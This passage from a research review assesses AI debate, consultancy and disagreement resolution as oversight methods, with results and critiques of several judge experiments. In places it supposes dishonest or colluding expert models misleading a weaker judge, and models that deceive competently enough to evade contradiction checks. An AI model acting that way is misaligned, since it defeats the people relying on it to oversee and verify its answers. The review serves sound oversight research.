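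Michael also objected that the experiment did not test adversarial debate. The critic reasons about whether the solution is right before it takes a side, and both debaters can see that reasoning. This sounded to Michael like "a scaffolded grader". Elasky and colleagues accepted that their debate is not adversarial and said they hope to train models under both kinds of rules.

The results support Michael here. A judge who always copied the critic's opinion would have been right 91% of the time for the Gemini pairing, 78% for Opus and 89% for Qwen3.5-122B. The real judges scored 92%, 81% and 88% with debate. In the paper, the team cites a review of transcripts by a version of Claude Opus and reports that these judges usually did their own checking. But a judge can write out a check and still adopt the critic's answer. In the June update, the team suspects that the judges were mostly rubber-stamping,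 because judges do so much worse when the critic is wrong.

The experiment shows that a weak judge benefits from a second opinion from a stronger model that is trying to be right. It provides little evidence about a critic that is trying to mislead. Another reader pointed out that the critic and judge always came from the same model family and may share blind spots, a possibility the team planned to test.

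Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026) comes closer to an adversarial test. The debaters were Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, and the tasks were programming, ARC-AGI-1 puzzles and formal proofs. For each question, the researchers sampled 50 solutions and 50 critiques of each solution, then selected the solutions the judge found most convincing and the critiques that hurt those solutions most.

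The experiment measured whether the selected solutions were correct, not whether the judge's decisions were. On the programming tasks, selecting solutions for the judge's approval without a critic made them less accurate. Adding a critic reversed this. But a critic selected for winning did no measurably better than an ordinary one, so the experiment detected no benefit from competition between the two sides. With only 28 questions in the main analysis, it could easily have missed a small effect.

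A further reply from the proposer helped on programming and puzzles but hurt on formal proofs. In this experiment, the replies affected which solution was selected, whereas Elasky and colleagues, who found that replies made no difference, measured verdicts on a fixed solution.

### Experts who really disagree

In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) collected real disagreements by asking pairs of strong models expert-level multiple-choice questions and keeping the 620 cases in which exactly one model was right. One pair was GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4, and the other was GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking. The judges were two much weaker models, GPT-4o-mini and Gemma-3-4B.

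The questions came from GPQA, SuperGPQA (which covers 285 graduate-level subjects) and Humanity's Last Exam, a difficult benchmark. Each expert defended its original answer for five turns in debate, and wrote five turns of argument in double consultancy.

In their own method, disagreement resolution, the researchers ask the experts to cooperate. After reading each other's arguments, the experts look for the crux, the premise or step their disagreement depends on. Each then keeps its answer or adopts the other one. They stop when they agree or after five turns, and the judge gives a final answer.

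| Judge accuracy | GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 | GLM-4.6 and Kimi K2 Thinking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | 19.2% | 19.9% | 19.6% |
| Debate | 52.2% | 46.3% | 49.2% |
| Double consultancy | 59.3% | 54.6% | 57.0% |
| Disagreement resolution | 56.5% | 67.6% | 62.1% |

Debate's whole 30-point gain over direct answering came from narrowing the judge's options. A judge working alone chooses among all the answers, while a judge in a debate chooses between the experts' two. Choosing between those two at random would score 50%, and debate did no better. On Humanity's Last Exam, judges with debate scored below that, between 33% and 44%.

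In Jiang and colleagues' results, double consultancy was more accurate than debate in eight of the 12 combinations of judge, experts and dataset, and its accuracy was 8 points higher on average. Their statement that the interactive methods generally beat double consultancy therefore does not hold for debate. The experts were arguing for answers they had actually given, so reluctance to defend an assigned answer cannot explain debate's lower accuracy.

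Disagreement resolution did best on average, but the judge had almost no part in it. The experts reached agreement in at least 96% of cases, and GPT-4o-mini accepted the agreed answer in 605 of 607 cases. The method's accuracy is therefore roughly the share of disagreements that the experts settle correctly. When GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 discussed Humanity's Last Exam, they usually settled on the wrong answer, and judges scored about 19 points lower than with double consultancy.

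Always siding with Claude Sonnet 4 in the first set and Kimi K2 Thinking in the second would have scored 64.6%, slightly better than any of the methods, but a supervisor may not know which expert is better. Jiang and colleagues assume that the experts are sincere, and they acknowledge that a dishonest model would undermine both their method and debate. Two experts with the same reason to mislead would be a serious problem for a judge who accepts whatever they agree on.

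### What the capability theorem requires

Jiang and colleagues also prove a theorem about when advice can be relied on to help. Let κ_J be the judge's capability and κ₁ and κ₂ those of the two consultants. Suppose that no permitted form of discussion between the consultants lowers the judge's expected accuracy, and that at least one form raises it. The theorem then says that

κ_J < max(κ₁, κ₂),

so at least one consultant must be more capable than the judge.

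Intuitively, a judge who adopts a consultant's answer will be as accurate as that consultant. If neither consultant is more accurate than the judge, this cannot improve the judge's accuracy and may reduce it.

The result depends on several assumptions:

- A single number describes each participant's capability, and the same increasing function turns that number into accuracy when answering alone.
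- The two consultants start with different answers, one of which is correct.
- At each turn, a consultant can only keep its answer or switch to the other one.

As written, the assumption about capability also includes the inequality that the theorem is supposed to prove. The theorem has content only if we leave that part out.

The first assumption is the most restrictive. A judge who is good at chemistry could learn from a consultant who is good at physics, even if both have the same average accuracy. Under the theorem, such gains are possible but not guaranteed for every form of discussion. The theorem also does not address whether a more capable consultant will help. All the experts in this experiment were more accurate than the judges, but the judges' accuracy after debate was still no better than chance.

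Elasky and colleagues' results suggest that solving ability is the wrong capability to compare between debater and judge. In all five of their original pairings, the debater solved more problems than the judge. The gpt-oss debater, for example, solved 68% of the code problems, while its judge solved 59%. But when the same two models had to decide whether a given solution was correct, the debater did slightly worse than the judge, and debate did not help.

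## Judges who already hold a belief

The judges in most of these experiments had no prior opinion on the questions they were asked. Few people have views about an obscure science-fiction story, and judges in the New York University study nearly always started close to 50–50. But someone asked whether a vaccine works usually has an opinion before hearing any arguments. Confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that fits what one already believes, could lead a mistaken judge to dismiss the better argument. A persuasive advocate could also talk a judge out of a correct belief.

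Accuracy at the end of a session doesn't show whether judges corrected mistakes or made new ones. If 60 of 100 judges are right before a debate and 60 are right afterwards, perhaps nobody changed their answer, or perhaps 20 corrected a mistake while 20 others made one. Three papers from 2025 and 2026 therefore report experiments in which judges answered both before and after hearing from the AI. Each judge's first answer also serves as a direct-answering baseline for that judge.

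### Claims about COVID-19

Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, chose judges by their beliefs about COVID-19. They surveyed 650 people and kept 34 with mainstream views and 34 sceptics. The sceptics thought that the virus was man-made and that vaccines or masks did not work. The judges assessed claims from a set of 121 that experts had checked against journal articles. One claim was that men often have more antibodies than women after exposure.

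GPT-4o played the advocates, who could cite web pages, including misinformation the researchers had collected to support the false side. The judges could not read the sources. Both procedures lasted three rounds and allowed judges to ask questions. There were 448 sessions of each. The researchers assigned the consultant's side, which was correct in about half of the consultancy sessions.

| Judges | Debate: before | Debate: after | Consultancy: before | Consultancy: after | Debate's final lead |
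|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% | 71.1% | 63.4% | 55.9% | 15.2 points |
| Sceptical | 62.0% | 69.0% | 59.3% | 64.3% | 4.7 points |
| All | 63.2% | 70.1% | 61.4% | 60.0% | 10.1 points |

The 15.2 and 4.7 that the abstract calls improvements in accuracy are debate's percentage-point leads over consultancy. Debate raised accuracy by about 7 points in both groups. The leads differ because consultancy made mainstream judges 7.5 points less accurate and sceptics 5 points more accurate.

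In the published session counts, consultants misled sceptics less often than mainstream judges. Mainstream judges accepted 86% of the consultants' correct answers and 71% of their wrong ones, while sceptics accepted 82% and 53%. This difference between the groups may be due to chance, since a test of whether debate's advantage depended on the judge's beliefs gave p = 0.13. Debate's 4.7-point lead among sceptics was not significant either (p = 0.2). A figure caption in the paper gives p < 0.01 for the same lead, but 0.2 is the plausible value given about 220 sessions per procedure.

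The two groups started with similar accuracy, because people can believe in vaccines without knowing how antibody levels differ between men and women. A more direct test of confirmation bias compares cases where the consultant argued for the answer the judge had just given with cases where the consultant argued against it. The table shows how often judges ended up agreeing with the consultant.

| Consultant's answer | Judge had agreed at first | Judge had disagreed at first |
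|---|---|---|
| Correct | 90% | 75% |
| Wrong | 81% | 51% |

Judges accepted an answer more readily if they already believed it, and the difference was larger for wrong answers. Some of this is reasonable, since a judge's first answer may come from real knowledge. But consultants arguing for the wrong answer persuaded about half of the judges who had started with the right one.

The experiment's design weakens its comparison of debate with consultancy. All 68 judges completed consultancy first. The researchers then invited 51 of them to judge debates, choosing those who had engaged thoughtfully and explained their reasoning well. The debate judges were therefore more practised and more carefully selected. They were only 1.8 points more accurate before the debates began, but they may have been better at weighing arguments, and the experiment can't separate that from the effect of debate.

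This first version of the paper tests climate claims with AI judges only. The abstract of the NeurIPS version, *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, reports human judges on both COVID-19 and climate claims, with debate leading consultancy by 4 to 10 points. The 10-point lead was on COVID-19, so the lead on climate was presumably nearer 4.

### Technologies that few people know about

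Carro and colleagues chose subjects on which people would have weaker beliefs, such as 3D-printed organs, nuclear fusion and mirror-image molecules. Participants first picked one of two general statements, for example that humans have or have not built reliable supersonic aircraft. The researchers used these choices to balance how many people started with true and false beliefs.

Participants then chose between two specific statements and said how confident they were. In the aircraft example, the true statement was that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, which constrained an existing market. The false statement was that the United States funded exploratory research and concluded that such flights were not viable. Participants' general and specific beliefs matched about 67% of the time.

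After three rounds of debate or consultancy, participants answered the specific question again. Each person took part in only one session and was instructed not to look anything up.

| | People | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate, true general belief | 47 | 61.7% | 70.2% |
| Debate, false general belief | 45 | 20.0% | 44.4% |
| **Debate, all** | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| Consultancy, true general belief | 48 | 60.4% | 58.3% |
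| Consultancy, false general belief | 32 | 37.5% | 34.4% |
| **Consultancy, all** | 80 | 51.25% | 48.75% |

The overall gain with debate was significant, while the change with consultancy had a p-value of 1.0. People who started with a false general belief gained most from debate, but the gain was not significant in either belief group alone.

Another 89 people read a debate and then answered a question about a different aspect of the same technology. They were right 58.4% of the time. The researchers read this as a sign that the benefit carries over, but with so few people, the score is statistically indistinguishable from guessing.

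### What 80 people can and cannot show

The data gave no sign that consultancy changed accuracy overall (p = 1.0), though many individuals changed their answers. Of the 80 people, 16 went from wrong to right and 18 from right to wrong. A rough 95% confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from a loss of 17 percentage points to a gain of 12, so the p-value does not rule out a sizeable effect in either direction.

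A significant change with debate and no significant change with consultancy also doesn't establish that debate is better. After the sessions, the debate group was 9 points ahead, with a 95% interval from about −6 to +24. Comparing the changes gives debate a lead of 19 points, with an interval from about 2 to 36. That is better evidence for debate, but it depends on the debate group having started 10 points lower.

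The low start matters because people who are guessing may answer differently when asked again. A group that happens to start below 50% would then tend to improve even if it heard no arguments. Neither Carro and colleagues nor Rahman and colleagues included people who answered twice without hearing arguments, so we can't tell how much of debate's gain came from this effect. Asking for an answer first could also work against debate, if people then feel committed to defending that answer.

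### Debate mainly protected correct answers

Judges' answers before and after a debate or consultancy can show how often they corrected a mistake and how often they abandoned a correct answer. These rates come from the numbers reported in the two papers. For COVID-19 they cover only mainstream judges, because Rahman and colleagues give the sceptics' full breakdown for debate only in a chart.

| | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
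|---|---|---|
| COVID-19, debate | 43% | 13% |
| COVID-19, consultancy | 42% | 36% |
| Technologies, debate | 35% | 11% |
| Technologies, consultancy | 41% | 44% |

In both experiments, debate was no better than consultancy at correcting wrong answers, but far fewer judges gave up a right answer under debate. In consultancy, a judge who starts out right and is assigned a consultant arguing for the wrong answer hears nobody defend the correct one. Sceptics in the COVID-19 experiment did not change their answers significantly differently under the two procedures (p = 0.39), so this pattern may not hold for everyone.

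Judges who are confident in a wrong answer are the hardest to correct. Among judges in the COVID-19 experiment who started with at least 70% confidence in a wrong answer, 33% corrected it after a debate and 42% after consultancy. The difference was not significant (p = 0.29), but the result gives no reason to think debate is especially good at overcoming confirmation bias. In a debate, a mistaken judge hears arguments for the correct answer, but also new arguments for the answer they already believe.

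Debate had a clearer benefit for judges' confidence. In the technology experiment, average confidence rose from 57% to 73% with consultancy, but accuracy did not improve. With debate, confidence rose from 58% to 68% and accuracy rose too. Rahman and colleagues used the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome, where lower is better and always saying 50% scores 0.25. Debate improved the score from 0.272 to 0.231, while consultancy worsened it from 0.266 to 0.335, so judges who heard a consultant would have scored better by always saying 50%.

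### AI judges with assigned beliefs

Rahman and colleagues also had GPT-4o judge the claims while playing one of the human participants. Its instructions included that person's age, politics, religion and answers to questions about COVID-19.

| Judge | Accuracy with debate |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o with a persona that the debaters could see | 78.5% |
| GPT-4o with a persona hidden from the debaters | 77.3% |
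| Qwen2.5-7B, no persona | 70.7% |
| Human participants | 70.1% |
| GPT-4o, no persona | 69.8% |

Debate beat consultancy with every kind of judge, by as much as 19 points for Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. The researchers see AI judges with personas as promising supervisors. But it is unclear why a model's accuracy should rise to 78% when it plays a person who is right 70% of the time.

The personas also did little to reproduce the human judges' verdicts on debates. GPT-4o agreed with the human judges 67.9% of the time without a persona and 66.1% with one. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time, and whose mistakes were unrelated, would agree on about 61% of claims. But in consultancy, personas raised agreement from 52.2% to 64.7%.

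Carro and colleagues assigned their AI judges a true or false general belief about each technology. When Claude Sonnet 4 was the judge, debate strengthened the assigned belief. Accuracy rose from 91% to 93% when the belief was true and fell from 13% to 8% when it was false. Consultancy weakened the belief, lowering accuracy from 92% to 75% when it was true and raising it from 11% to 21% when it was false. The overall averages hardly changed in either procedure, so reporting only those would have hidden both effects.

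Other models behaved differently. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall accuracy rose from 50% to 60% after debates, and its accuracy when assigned a false belief rose from 4% to 20%. GPT-5.2's accuracy when assigned a false belief fell from 17% to 6%. The instructions told judges to answer from the assigned point of view but to revise it if the debate gave them strong reasons. The researchers acknowledge that some of these results may reflect how each model balanced the two instructions.

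Without an assigned belief, Claude Sonnet 4 lost 8 points of accuracy after consultancy, slightly more than after debate. The accuracy of Gemma-3-4B, a small open model, dropped from 72.3% to 47.5% after debate, which is no better than guessing.

### Judges who know what the model thinks

A supervisor's strongest prior belief may be about the AI itself. Recchia and colleagues point out that people who check a model's work have often seen its answer already, and may assume that a capable model is right. In *Confirmation bias*, they report two experiments in which participants knew that the model was usually but not always correct.

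The first experiment had 192 participants, who each answered four two-option questions on contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. GPT-3.5 had answered three of each person's four questions correctly when the researchers asked it directly. Participants estimated the probability of each answer, questioned GPT-3.5 in an open chat and then gave a new estimate. Before the chat, half of them also read a model-written argument for each answer. This step resembles double consultancy because neither argument replied to the other.

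People were right 55% of the time before the chat. Afterwards, those who had read both arguments were right 73% of the time and the others 69%, but reading the arguments had no significant overall benefit. Always accepting the model's original answer would have scored 75%.

Two-sided advice made people more cautious. The odds they gave the model's original answer rose about threefold, compared with fivefold for people who had not read the arguments. On questions where that answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate (p < 0.001). This analysis was exploratory, and the model's answer was wrong on only a quarter of the questions. The AI judges that Kenton and colleagues tested had been similarly cautious in open debate, but they also rejected more of the model's right choices. Recchia and colleagues did not find this drawback.

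Questioning the model worked less well than the scores might suggest. Participants reached the correct answer in 72 conversations about questions that the model had originally got wrong. In 20 of these, the model argued for the correct answer during the chat, so a participant who trusted it would have been right. In another 40, participants noticed a contradiction in the model's replies or pieced the answer together from them. Recchia and colleagues doubt that looking for contradictions would work against a model that deceives competently.

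In the second experiment, researchers paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. Participants gave an initial estimate, read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, and then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online without AI tools. Half also received a list of research questions written by the model. Participants with the list scored 73% and those without it scored 74% (p = 0.19), while GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time.

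After their research, participants in both groups were more confident in GPT-4's answers, including the wrong ones. Confirmation bias could explain this if people searched mainly for support, but the questions were hard for non-experts, so a neutral search might also have misled them. No participant read a case for the other answer, so the experiment can't show whether two-sided advice would have made the research more useful.

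A judge's existing knowledge can also make an oversight method look better than it is. Recchia and colleagues reanalysed an earlier experiment in which people who chatted with a model outscored both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who kept chatting after the first exchange were less likely to answer correctly. The participants as a group may have done well just by answering the questions they knew and deferring to the model on the rest. That advantage would shrink as models come to know everything their supervisors know.

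### What the judges could check

All the experiments measured the same people's accuracy before and after a debate or consultancy, except where Carro and colleagues changed the question between the two answers. The experiments differ more in whether the same people tried both procedures and in what evidence judges could check.

| Experiment | What human judges could check | Same people in both conditions? |
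|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues | The advocates' replies to questions, but not their sources | Mostly, with consultancy always first |
| Carro and colleagues | A consultant's replies to questions, and nothing beyond the transcript in debate | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, first experiment | The model's replies in an open chat | No |
| Recchia and colleagues, second experiment | Anything online, except AI tools | No |

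The two experiments that compared debate with consultancy gave judges no way to confirm a disputed fact. A debater could cite a study of masks or a ban on supersonic flights, and the judge had to decide whether to believe it. On QuALITY, software at least confirmed that each quote came from the story. Only the freelancers in the second experiment by Recchia and colleagues could look for outside evidence, and they started from a single answer. No experiment here gave judges with strong opinions both an opposing case and a way to check it, although a doctor or policymaker using AI advice could often check.
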